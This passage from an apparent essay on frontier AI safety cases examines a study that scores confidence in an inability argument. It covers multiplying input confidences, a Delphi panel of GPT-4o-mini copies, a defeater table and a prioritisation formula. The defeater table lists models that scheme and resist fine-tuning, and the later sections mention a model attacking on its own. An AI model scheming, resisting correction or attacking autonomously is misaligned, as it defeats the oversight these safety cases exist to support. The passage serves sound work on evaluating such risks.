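In this calculation, better elicitation helps more than better proxy tasks. Raising the 0.6 to 0.8 through better elicitation gives 0.72, while raising the 0.9 to 0.95 by improving the proxy tasks gives only 0.57.

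The 0.54 is not quite the probability that the model is harmless, because the rule leaves out the possibility that a badly tested model is weak anyway. If half of such models were weak, the probability of inability would be 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. The 0.54 also covers only the abilities that the risk models led someone to test, and it would be the same whether or not the model might attack on its own.

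The bigger difficulty is that an assessor would have had as much justification for 0.8 as for 0.6. Using 0.8 would have raised the result from barely above 50% to a level a hurried executive might accept.

### A trial of Assurance 2.0 on the template

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried to obtain such figures in a more disciplined way by applying Assurance 2.0 to the template.

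In their detailed example, the claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. A side-claim is that no time is lost between these stages. They raise two defeaters. Attackers have sometimes used new techniques for weeks without anyone noticing, and executives under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure.

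Barrett, Fox and colleagues then assigned hypothetical confidences of between 0.6 and 0.9 to the seven inputs (three items of evidence and four side-claims). Multiplying these gave a confidence of 0.17 in the claim, and adding up the doubts instead gave a confidence of zero. To reach 95% confidence in this one claim, each input would need a confidence of about 99.3%. By the same arithmetic, each input in an argument with 70 inputs would need about 99.93%. They expect even 99.3% to be extremely hard to justify, since some of the inputs are predictions about what people will do.

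Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example in 2025 with their newer rules. They concluded that multiplication was still the correct rule because each stage depends on the one before it. Their result of about 22% is higher than the earlier figure only because they left out the side-claim that no time is lost, not because of the newer rules.

The study's most original part is its attempt to replace individual opinion with a repeatable procedure. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a probability, see a summary of one another's answers and estimate again. Barrett, Fox and colleagues used 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, in place of the experts and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and ended early if the estimates were close enough.

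On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the procedure was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the outcomes more closely. Barrett, Fox and colleagues then applied it to the template's eight defeaters:

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it holds |
|---|---|
| Attackers' private data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
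| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Testers cannot see every enhancement | 62% |
| Models scheme and resist fine-tuning | 19% |

Repeated runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it does make the figures reproducible. But 50 copies of one model were trained on the same data and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The success on Metaculus may not carry over, because those questions had definite answers by a definite date, whereas "combined scores miss real capabilities" is true to some extent of almost any test. The 19% for scheming comes from a model with a knowledge cutoff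 of October 2023.

They use such estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first. After any that threaten the logic of the argument, they rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater holds + effect on confidence) / effort

With their hypothetical inputs, undetected attacks score 1.38 and an ignored shutdown procedure scores 0.85. Adding the first two terms is a weakness, because a likely defeater ranks high even if it hardly matters. Undetected attacks would still score 1.25 and come first if they had no effect on confidence. Multiplying the two terms would avoid this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the ranking.

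They also identify a problem that no choice of numbers would solve. Under Assurance 2.0, a residual doubt, such as whether a developer would detect a novel attack, can be accepted only after its risk has been assessed. But nobody can say how likely a novel attack is or how much damage it would do. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the system could withstand attacks nobody predicted.

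Their checklist of defeaters covers insiders, organised groups and low-skilled attackers, but not a model that attacks by itself. This omission is understandable in a study of misuse, but a developer who completed the whole checklist could still overlook the premise that failed in July 2026. They recommend bringing in challengers from outside the company, who would have a better chance of noticing that premise.

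They conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for measuring how much to trust it. They think it is more realistic to aim for a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators than for a trustworthy number.

### The methods against four faults

The template has an example of each way a premise can be weak. The premise that experts gain nothing from a model that cannot help beginners is unstated. The premise that testers can go wrong in only two ways is stated but unsupported. The premise that elicitation was adequate has support, but that support is weak where attackers have better data than the testers. The premise of inability itself was plausible for the leading models of 2024 but is false for Astra.

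The table's ratings are judgements of how each method performed on this one argument, and they might differ for another argument.

| Method | Premise unwritten | Declared but unsupported | Weakly supported | True once and now false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context as explanation only | Good when a definition hides the gap, as with "uplift" | Limited; can show that the premise is false as worded | No help | No help |
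| Side-claims | Good, if the author writes a specific condition for each step | Makes the premise easy to find, but the author may leave it as an assumption | Limited; shows which step depends on the evidence | No help unless someone reopens the case |
| Claim points and deficits | Some help, if the author asks whether the evidence is the right kind | Good, but only where the author places a claim point | Best; separates the quality of evidence from its relevance | Some help, if someone reviews the deficits again |
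| Search for defeaters | Good, but depends on who searches | Good; a doubt leaves the claim unsupported until someone answers it | Good | Good, if the search continues after release |
| Recorded assumption and warning sign | No help | Adds no support, but makes someone responsible for the premise | Some help; may show that the evidence misled people | Best, if the sign comes before the harm |
| Calculated confidence | No help | Shows the effect of a doubt that the assessor already has | Shows which known doubt most needs work | No help until someone enters a new figure |
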